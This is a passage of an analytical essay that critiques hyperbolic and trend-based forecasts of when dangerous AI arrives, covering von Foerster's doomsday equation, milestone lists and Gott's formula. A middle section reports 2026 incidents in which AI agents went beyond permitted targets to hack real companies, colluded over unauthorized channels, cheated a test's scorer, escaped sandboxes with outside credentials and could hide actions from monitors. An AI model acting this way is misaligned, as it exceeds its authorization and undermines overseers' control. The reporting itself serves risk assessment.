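| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8.0 |

For more than 30 years the curve was below the actual world population. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The curve then rose far above the actual population.

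But the growth rate had fallen below what the curve required much earlier. According to bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2 per cent a year and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020. The curve required 1.6 per cent in 1963, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 14 per cent in 2020. The historian Andrey Korotayev dates the departure from the curve to the early 1970s in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), while other accounts put it around 1993. These dates are compatible because growth fell below the required rate in the 1970s, when the total population was still above the curve, and the curve took another two decades to catch up. The change was therefore not visible in the total population alone for 20 years.

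Critics objected to the model at once. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) is an 11-page debate in *Science* that included von Foerster's team. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports the complaint that the equation ignored practical limits on how quickly people can multiply. This complaint was correct. Women of child-bearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so even if each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by only about 25 per cent a year. The curve requires faster growth than that from about late 2022.

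Von Foerster didn't expect the population to become infinite. In 1960 TIME reported that he used his equation to draw attention to accelerating growth, and that he proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Rocha, who knew him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha reads it as an argument that past data can't predict a system that regulates itself.

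The predicted day passed with the population somewhat above eight billion. Euronews' *Doomsday study's prediction of the end of the world* (2026) reported the failure on 12 November, one day before the predicted date. The margin of error lasts until 2032, but moving the singularity to that year doesn't fix the curve, which still gives nearly 18 billion people in 2022 if the other constants are unchanged. A hyperbolic forecast also makes predictions for the years before its singularity, so it can fail well before that date.

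### More people, more ideas, more people

A curve that fitted two thousand years of data so well needs an explanation. The usual one is a feedback loop between population and technology, which the economist Michael Kremer set out in 1993 and Korotayev developed further. Suppose that people multiply until they reach the number their technology $A$ can feed, so $N = bA$. Suppose also that every person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and that each idea improves technology by the same percentage:

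$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,N A.$$

Multiplying by $b$ gives $dN/dt = cN^2$, which is the hyperbolic rule with $k = 1$. A larger population produces more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people.

Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. When the ice melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off four regions from one another: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. By 1500, the regions with more land, and so room for more people, had more advanced technology and denser populations. The loop predicts this pattern, but four or five regions are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides size.

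The loop broke when better technology stopped leading to more people. As families grew richer, they had fewer children, and the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing smaller families. Turchin's explanation is that humans can't reproduce fast enough to follow the hyperbolic curve, but this doesn't fit the timing. In the 1960s people were reproducing faster than the curve required, and the biological limit was still half a century away.

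Only half of the feedback loop has gone, because people still have ideas. If population $N$ is constant, $dA/dt = cNA$ means that technology $A$ grows exponentially and never reaches a singularity. If ideas also get harder to find, growth is slower than exponential. Anyone who uses the old hyperbola to forecast AI must therefore explain what has replaced the extra people.

### One hyperbola or several?

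Using more recent data, Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that no single hyperbola fits the whole population record. Population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE and slightly faster than exponentially after that. The curve that fits the years before 1700 has its singularity in 3130. Around 1693 growth roughly quadrupled, and the data from 1700 to 2000 fit a new curve with its singularity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

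This undermines one of the more impressive claims in the 1960 paper by von Foerster's team, that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. On Yakovenko's fit, someone who extended the trend in 1690 would have been wrong by 11 centuries, because the earlier data contained no sign of the Industrial Revolution.

The recent date is also less certain than a figure like 2026.87 suggests. Yakovenko cites earlier fits by Johansen and Sornette, who tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A small change in the curve's assumed shape therefore moves the date by 20 years.

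Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak:

$$N(t) = \frac{C}{\sqrt{(t_s - t)^2 + \tau^2}}.$$

Far from 2030 this is almost the same as the hyperbola, but at $t_s$ the population reaches a maximum of $C/\tau$. With Yakovenko's values, $C = 2.63 \times 10^{11}$ and $\tau = 32$ years, the maximum is about 8.2 billion. That already looks too low, because the population was 8.06 billion in mid-2023 and growth of 0.9 per cent a year would have taken it past that maximum by the end of 2025. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as bzh.life reports. Yakovenko is probably right that the hyperbola has ended, but the data from before the break can't determine what comes after it.

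### Panov's transitions

Big history studies cosmic, biological and human history as one sequence of major transitions, and some researchers in the field have looked for a hyperbolic pattern in their dates. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov listed 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991, including the first stone tools and the first cities. On average, each interval between revolutions was 2.67 times shorter than the one before.

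Intervals that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total. If the last interval lasted $d$ years, the remaining ones last

$$\frac{d}{2.67} + \frac{d}{2.67^2} + \frac{d}{2.67^3} + \dots = \frac{d}{2.67 - 1},$$

so infinitely many transitions take place before

$$t^* = t_{\text{last}} + \frac{d}{1.67}.$$

Panov used the whole series and got 2004, with a margin of 15 years. Turchin extends the series from its last two dates, the industrial revolution of 1830 and the information revolution of 1950. These are 120 years apart, which gives $1950 + 72 = 2022$ (Turchin rounds the steps and gets 2021). He then uses 1991 (the end of the Cold War and the start of the internet) and 2012 (the deep-learning revolution) instead. These are 21 years apart, which moves the singularity to 2024.6.

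The formula always puts the singularity 0.6 of an interval after the latest event. We can see what this does by applying it to earlier pairs, mostly from Panov's list, with midpoints where he gives a range:

| Last two events | Interval | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Farming (8500 BCE), cities (3500 BCE) | 5,000 years | about 500 BCE |
| Cities, the first empires (650 BCE) | 2,850 years | about 1060 |
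| First empires, start of the Middle Ages (515) | 1,165 years | about 1210 |
| Middle Ages, start of the modern period (1500) | 985 years | 2090 |
| Modern period, steam and electricity (1835) | 335 years | 2036 |
| Information revolution (1950), end of the communist bloc (1991) | 41 years | 2016 |
| 1991, deep learning (2012) | 21 years | 2025 |
| Deep learning, ChatGPT (2022) | 10 years | 2028 |

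A forecaster in the ancient world who used this method would have expected history to end around 500 BCE. The dates since 1500 are closer together, as we would expect if history has been speeding up. But a forecaster can always find a recent event to add after a short interval, and adding it will put the predicted singularity a few years in the future.

The matching is also loose, because so many kinds of event can count as a transition that almost any year would have a candidate. Turchin notes that the pattern predicted transitions in 1994 and 2011. He matches the first to the internet and the end of the Cold War, and the second to neural networks, the growth of China and the Arab Spring. His revised series predicted a transition in 2020, when the Covid pandemic began, but he saw no other sign of history speeding up by the end of 2021.

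### Kurzweil's and Schmidhuber's lists

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a similar graph in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which expected a singularity in 2045. The best-documented version uses 27 milestones compiled by Theodore Modis, a physicist in Geneva. Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev points out that an exponential curve has no singularity and fits the data badly. He measured the number of milestones per year, $y$, and found that a hyperbola fits far better:

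$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}.$$

This curve gives about one major change per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. Panov's list gives almost the same curve, with 1.886 in place of 2.054 and a singularity in 2027. Von Foerster's curve also ends in 2027, when its end date is rounded to the nearest year.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber got 2040 from a simpler pattern, in which each interval between important changes is half as long as the last. He measured the intervals in human lifetimes of 80 years, which puts changes about eight, four and two lifetimes before the singularity, in 1400, 1720 and 1880. Because the intervals keep halving, all those after 1880 add up to the 160 years between 1720 and 1880, and $1880 + 160 = 2040$. Schmidhuber said that this apparent convergence might come from how people divide up their memory of the past, with more room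 for recent events.

### How a list of milestones makes a hyperbola

Schmidhuber's doubt applies to the other lists too. Modis took the year 2000 as the present, and each interval in his list, from the first stars to the middle of the twentieth century, covers between a third and three quarters of the time that remained until 2000 when it began. This pattern may be a law of history, but it is also how people tend to summarize the past, describing the most distant times in billions of years, prehistory in thousands of years and modern times in decades.

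A list of historical milestones will fit a hyperbola almost regardless of what is on it. Suppose someone places each milestone at random, between a third and three quarters of the way from the previous one to the present. The number of milestones per year is then between 1.3/T and 3/T, where T is the time from the previous milestone to the present. Over the whole list, T shrinks from ten billion years to about fifty. Random differences of a factor of two are tiny compared with that range, so on logarithmic axes a hyperbola will explain about 99.8 per cent of the variation. Korotayev finds it astonishing that his fits explain 99.9 per cent, but a list of arbitrary events would fit nearly as well.

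The good fit is also weak evidence for any particular date. Farming began about 11,000 years ago, so moving the singularity by 30 years changes the interval between them by only 0.3 per cent. Whether the curve ends in 2000, 2029 or 2045 therefore depends almost entirely on the last few events, which are the ones people are most likely to disagree about.

Korotayev's main defence is that Panov and Modis worked independently. He compared their references and found no source in common. Their lists of events also differ greatly, especially between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. He admits to "lots of complaints" about how they chose and dated events, and says he took their work seriously only when two such different lists gave nearly the same equation.

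This rules out copying, but it doesn't rule out a shared habit. Both authors ended their lists in the 1990s and spaced their events more closely towards the present. Independent lists made that way should give similar curves that end soon after the authors finished writing.

Korotayev also cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that population grew 2.5- to 2.8-fold from each of Panov's transitions to the next, close to the factor by which the intervals shrank. On a hyperbola with the same singularity date, population is inversely proportional to the time left before that date, so it grows 2.67-fold whenever the time left shrinks 2.67-fold. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the transitions are linked to population growth, since any dates spaced like Panov's would produce it, even if nothing important happened on them.

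Ben Garfinkel made a related criticism of the population data in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argues that estimates for early periods are largely guesswork and that a few separate accelerations fit the record about as well as one continuous one. Yakovenko's break around 1700 supports his argument.

### A slowdown, an explosion or a new mode of growth

Korotayev accepts that past growth was hyperbolic but does not expect it to keep accelerating without limit. He interprets the singularity date as a sign that the acceleration is ending and the pace of change will then slow, and he argues that the slowdown began decades before that date. His main example is slowing population growth, and he also cites slower growth in the world economy since about 1973. Modis likewise thinks that the rate of change peaked around 2000, although Kurzweil used Modis's list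 to argue the opposite. Panov studied the slowdown in scientific and technological growth soon after calculating his own singularity date.

Korotayev reissued the paper with the same conclusion in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). He adds that the historian Henry Adams calculated singularities for 1921 and 2025 in 1909, and that two separate fits to world economic output gave 2005. Another Russian author, Sergey Grinchenko, got 1981. Including the predictions that failed, the dates from this method span more than a century, and Turchin's table seems to select those that had not yet passed or had only just passed.

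Korotayev's reading fits what happened to population better than Turchin's, but it isn't a safe forecast for technology. Birth rates fell for reasons that have no obvious bearing on how fast machines improve, and AI has advanced quickly since Korotayev first published his reading.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) models the output of the world economy over about 12,000 years and includes random shocks, so it gives a probability distribution over singularity dates instead of one date. The median is 2047. Of the historical models, this one comes closest to giving the curve $F$, but its distribution is for the date of infinite output, not of dangerous AI, and Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally. The model also predicted faster growth in recent decades than occurred, which suggests that the loop weakened for the economy too.

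In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described economic history as three exponential modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry) rather than a hyperbola. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and lasted until the economy was a few hundred times larger. If the pattern continued, a fourth mode might begin within a century, with an economy that doubled in days. Hanson called this a weak suggestion, which seems fair because it rests on only two changes of mode. Still, his model fits Yakovenko's break better than a hyperbola does, and it implies that a fast new period could begin with little warning in the earlier data.

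### Could AI restore the loop?

Turchin suggests adding computers to the population, since the combined total is still growing fast. Counting phones and games consoles doesn't help much because they don't have ideas, but the suggestion becomes more interesting if AI systems can do research. In an essay carried by SSC Podcast (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that growth stopped accelerating when more money no longer produced more researchers, and that AI could restore this connection because a rich society can buy more of it. He calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

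The rule from the start of this section shows what this would take. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms and $L$ the amount of research work, so that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} L^{\mu}.$$

As in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a larger $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. While people do the research, $L$ changes slowly. If AI systems did all of it on a fixed number of chips, better algorithms would let the same chips do more research, and $L$ would grow in proportion to $A$. Then

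$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1+\mu-\beta},$$

which is the hyperbolic rule with $k = \mu - \beta$. The loop runs away only if extra research effort helps more than the growing difficulty of ideas hurts.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of algorithms doubles every eight months, a growth rate of about 1.04 a year. If so, the wait until the singularity, $1/(k g_0)$, is under four years if $k = 0.25$ and nearly ten if $k = 0.1$. If $k$ is zero or negative, there is no singularity, and progress is exponential or slower. Estimates of $\mu$ and $\beta$ are too rough to settle whether $k$ is positive. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so a shortage of chips would lower $\mu$.

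The loop also needs AI to do nearly all of the research. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only five times faster.

The best evidence of a speed-up is the faster rise of Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025. A restored feedback loop would produce such an acceleration, but so would more chips or better training on tasks that are easy to check. A single speed-up could also be either the start of a hyperbola or a jump to a faster exponential. To tell them apart, we would need to see the rate keep rising as the systems improve, and Epoch AI's index of public models has shown little sign of this since 2024.

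Naam's much shorter time horizons for OpenAI's own research tasks and METR's finding that models are poor at designing new tests of AI are evidence to the contrary. AI can take over many short tasks while people still decide what is worth trying, and the speed of research then depends on those people.

The evidence so far therefore suggests that AI is a tool that speeds up human researchers rather than a new population of researchers. Even if that changed, developers or governments could still break the loop by choosing to train fewer models, much as families broke the population loop by choosing to have fewer children.

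Even a modest chance that the loop closes could justify an early date. A forecaster who sees a 20 per cent chance that AI takes over nearly all AI research by 2028 and, if that happens, a 25 per cent chance that $k$ is then well above zero, should see a 5 per cent chance that runaway progress begins by that year. Both probabilities have to come from evidence about AI research, not from von Foerster's curve or Panov's list.

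## Evidence from present AI systems and incidents

Anyone who puts the earliest plausible date in the future assumes that dangerous AI does not already exist. We can check this assumption against tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026 for two of Turchin's three types of dangerous AI: AI that helps people with dangerous research and AI that acts independently.

### Help with dangerous research

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce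 human experts.

That judgement has become harder. In June Anthropic said its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it gave specialists 16 hours to work on research problems with Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Assuming eight-hour days, that is roughly a sevenfold speed-up. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have put it above that threshold.

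The CB-2 threshold also changed during the year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, so a model that met the old threshold might not meet the new one.

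*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is the best experiment on whether AI helps people in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet alone. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Of the novices with language models, 5.2 per cent completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. Models already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so the trial suggests that these scores do little to predict what a beginner can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

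However, those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore compatible with models doing anything from cutting a novice's chance of success to about a fifth to nearly tripling it.

It also used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. Anthropic's exercises do use newer models, but they rely on people's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. The most useful experiment for Turchin's first type of danger would compare trained scientists working with and without a current model. Some trained people are evidently interested in such help, since CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September that the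 company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

### Independent action

OpenAI classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was the first model to reach it.

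OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials run by experts, it also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

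The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network to test whether AI models can carry out a complete cyberattack, which takes 32 steps on this network. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, that success rate would require about 96 per cent reliability on each. A small gain in reliability, to 98 per cent, would raise the success rate from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise models for setting off alarms.

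In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents communicated through unauthorized channels, got onto the internet and entered the company's systems. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt adds in a summary that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring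 program to accept their cheating.

METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. This is reassuring about the agents' aims, but less reassuring about control, because hundreds of them cooperated for days on something nobody had asked for. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

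According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of these warning signs and failed to act on others.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases that other developers found once they looked. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Meta's Muse into one. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and a lawsuit by the state of California alleges 80 incidents of lost control.

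These numbers may make independent action look more common than it is. Most of the cases KTVU describes happened during security tests in which developers had asked the models to hack something. The models went beyond their permitted targets, but they didn't start hacking unprompted. Still, four developers had the problem, so one company's training methods are unlikely to be the cause.

### What a developer's threshold measures

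A global catastrophe would take much more than a model crossing one of these thresholds. To cause one by hacking, an attacker would have to disable systems that people depend on in many countries, and keep them disabled for longer than people could cope without them. OpenAI's definition covers breaking in, but not the scale of the damage or the speed of repair. Anthropic's two biological thresholds differ in how new the weapon is, not in how many people it could kill. Even with a model above CB-2, an attacker would still need a laboratory, materials and a willing group of people.

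Developers also classify models as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says that the company could not rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. This is sensible safety policy, but it makes the label weaker evidence. If $D$ means that a model is dangerous and $T$ that its developer says it has crossed a threshold, then

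$$P(D \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(T \mid D)\,P(D) + P(T \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}.$$

Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 10 per cent probability that a model is dangerous. If the developer flags 90 per cent of dangerous models but also 30 per cent of harmless ones, a flag raises the probability only to 25 per cent. Without a flag, it falls to 1.6 per cent. But if the developer flags only 60 per cent of dangerous models, the probability without a flag is 6 per cent, which is still above Turchin's threshold.

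Self-reporting makes these error rates hard to estimate. A developer that declares a threshold crossed has to pay for stronger safeguards, which discourages it from doing so, though a dramatic warning can also advertise a product. Developers also make honest mistakes. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict when it disclosed the lapse. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

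Outside checks are still limited. METR wants independent investigators to trace the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, this could take weeks or months rather than six days. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers have not verified this.

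Simulated tests can overstate or understate the danger a model poses. A network without defenders makes a model look more capable than it would be against an alert company. But testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model may behave better because it treats the situation as a test. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened test environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that the newer model more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier ones did, so some of the improvement might disappear outside tests.

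### Has dangerous AI already arrived?

The argument that dangerous AI has arrived relies mostly on Turchin's first type, which only has to help people cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks one of its models could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and OpenAI says Astra can break into many well-protected systems. Safeguards keep most users from using this ability but don't remove it. The developer can switch them off, someone who stole the model could probably remove them with further training, and users sometimes get around them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once, though other safeguards might still stop them.

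AI should count as dangerous in Turchin's sense only if it makes a global catastrophe possible for people who couldn't otherwise cause one, or at least makes one considerably more likely. Helping a weapons researcher isn't enough, since a library does that too. No published test has shown that AI meets this standard. The laboratory trial found no clear benefit, the specialists' reports scored poorly on feasibility, and an attack on an undefended network is far less harmful than a global catastrophe.

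The evidence is weaker still for Turchin's second type, which he expects to do most tasks better than people. The Hugging Face agents took initiative and cooperated, but they did so to pursue a test score. Anthropic also says Opus 5.5 is still far from being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers.

It therefore seems unlikely that independently dangerous AI existed by December 2026. AI that gives dangerous help with research is harder to rule out, since nobody has run a controlled trial with current models and capable scientists. If a forecaster sees at least a 5 per cent chance that existing models qualify as dangerous, then the date by which they give dangerous AI a 5 per cent chance of existing has already passed.

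### Pauses and withheld models

Extrapolating a trend also assumes that developers will keep building at the same rate. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately slowed down several times:

| Developer | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | some frontier training, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | it restarted the largest paused run on 28 August |
| OpenAI | training of its most capable models, from 20 September | it resumed on 1 October |
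| OpenAI | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead |
| Anthropic | initial training of its next model, due in November | it postponed the start to January 2027 |

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a model being trained got limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had its own agents try to escape, and that they found more flaws for it to fix. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

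Anthropic has delayed training its latest AI model over safety concerns, though the delay did not follow a particular incident. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though he calls a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

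These delays are short compared with the uncertainty in the trends. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. If it lost that much time in every half-year, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 4.6 months. A six-week delay sets progress back by about a third of a doubling. These figures are probably too high, because work on algorithms and smaller experiments can continue while a large run is on hold. Withholding a release has even less effect on the earliest date, since the model already exists inside the company.

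One developer's pause also delays the most advanced AI only until a competitor catches up. According to Mathur, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. If every American developer stopped and Chinese developers kept their pace, the most advanced models would start improving again within a year. The delay could be longer if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models.

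Governments or the industry could agree on stronger measures. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Binding limits could delay a median date by years. They would delay a 5 per cent date less, because that date depends mainly on cases where limits come too late or somebody ignores them.

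## Combining the lines of evidence

A planner needs a single curve $F$, but the lines of evidence give a mixed set of dates. Turchin's case for an early date relies on these dates agreeing. Their agreement gives his case little support if the dates measure different things, or if the methods share so many assumptions that they were almost bound to agree.

### Turchin's summary table

Turchin collects his forecasts in a table near the end of the 2019 article. Its main column gives the earliest date of powerful AI, which he defines as the date by which the probability of its arrival reaches 5 per cent.

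| Method | Earliest date | What the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of experts | 2021 | a 5 per cent quantile |
| Hardware compared with the brain | "now", as of 2017 | a threshold that machines had already crossed |
| Performance of neural networks | 2022 | the year when several trends reach human level |
| Number of artificial neurons | 2021 | the year when IBM's chips match the brain's neuron count |
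| Historical analogies | 2022 | the year of the first atomic bomb, moved to the present |
| Hyperbolic models | 2025 | the start of turbulence before a singularity date |

Turchin concludes that the methods agree on the 2020s, but only the survey date is a 5 per cent quantile. The dates for networks and neurons are the years when a trend reaches a target, and he attaches no probability to them.

The medians in his table agree much less, with 2062 for the survey, 2030 for the singularity and 2025 for the size of Google's networks. The last is another extrapolated trend, and the article's text gives 2024 for it. The rows for training data and research funding are empty, although he had calculated 2021 to 2022 for the data. In the 2021 revision, Turchin replaced the table with a list of five lines of evidence for a 10 per cent chance before 2030.

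### How much independent evidence is there?

The lines of evidence depend on one another more than Turchin concedes. He acknowledges that the experts in the surveys watch the technology. Benchmark scores rise largely because developers use more computation, so experts who watch the benchmarks are also indirectly watching compute. Deep learning also affects the historical models, because Turchin added the deep-learning revolution of 2012 to Panov's list, which moved its singularity date to 2024. If deep learning had stalled in 2018, nearly every estimate in the table would have been wrong for the same reason.

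Suppose there are $n$ estimates of a date, each with a standard error of $\sigma$ years, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard error of their average is

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

If four estimates each have an error of 10 years and those errors are independent, their average has an error of 5 years. If the errors correlate at 0.7, the average has an error of 8.8 years, so the four together give only as much information as about 1.3 independent estimates. Averaging a hundred such correlated estimates would only reduce the error to 8.4 years. The 0.7 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real correlation.

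Correlated estimates also tend to be close together, because a shared error moves them all the same way, so their agreement isn't evidence that the shared error is small. The six dates in Turchin's table are closer still, with a standard deviation of 2.6 years. Six estimates with errors of 10 years and a correlation of 0.7 would be that close only about one time in twenty. His errors might be much smaller than 10 years, but the dates have a poor record, so it seems more likely that he had some of them in mind when he chose how to calculate the others.

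A low quantile of a combined distribution is a better cautious estimate than the earliest date given by any one method. The earliest of several noisy estimates is usually one with a large error in the early direction. With four independent estimates, it is on average about one standard error too early, or 10 years in this example. If the four estimates have a correlation of 0.7, the bias is nearly 6 years. The bias also grows with the number of methods, to 15 years for ten independent estimates, so adding bad methods could bring the date forward.

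### Gott's formula

Some methods ignore what AI can do and use only how long people have been trying to build it. If these methods gave the same early dates, that would be better evidence than another computing trend that gave them.

Turchin uses a formula that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. Suppose that AI research has lasted $t_p$ years and will end when somebody builds AI, and that we are observing it at a random moment in its history. The share of that history already behind us is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The probability that AI arrives within $x$ years is

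$$F(x) = \frac{x}{t_p + x}.$$

Turchin counts from 1951, so $t_p$ is 67 years in 2018. The median wait is also 67 years, which puts half of the probability before 2085. He calls this surprisingly close to the survey median of 2062, though the two dates are 23 years apart.

He then notes that the number of AI researchers has recently grown tenfold. He argues that if ten times as many people are ten times as likely to find the crucial idea, the wait shrinks to about 7 years, which gives 2025. He calls this speculation but says it supports his other dates.

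The shortening treats the extra researchers as if they had all arrived in 2018, although they had already done some of their work by then. Measuring research by the amount of work instead of by years would be more consistent. In the revision, Turchin assumes that the number of researchers grows tenfold a decade, so the total work done doubles about every three years. Gott's formula then puts the median in 2021, only three years after 2018. But as long as the growth continues, the median is three years away from whatever date the formula is applied. In 2018, this version would have given only a one in six chance that AI would still not have arrived by 2026.

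Even without Turchin's shortening, the original formula gives early dates, with a 5 per cent chance by 2021 and a 10 per cent chance by 2025. Those dates match his other lines of evidence, but they contain no information about AI, because the formula gives the same dates for any unfinished project that began in 1951. It also assumes that the project will eventually succeed, since $F$ approaches 1. And the observer isn't random, because people mostly ask about AI's arrival when the field is doing well.

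The revision turns this last point into another argument. Interest in this kind of reasoning has grown since the 1970s, and Turchin estimates that it doubles every 5 to 10 years. If growth continues until AI arrives, about half of all the people who ever ask the question will ask it during the last doubling, so someone who asks it is probably about a decade from the end. From this he gets a date around 2030. But someone could have made the same argument in 1995 and expected the end by 2005. Growth could also stop because people lose interest, without AI or a catastrophe having to follow.

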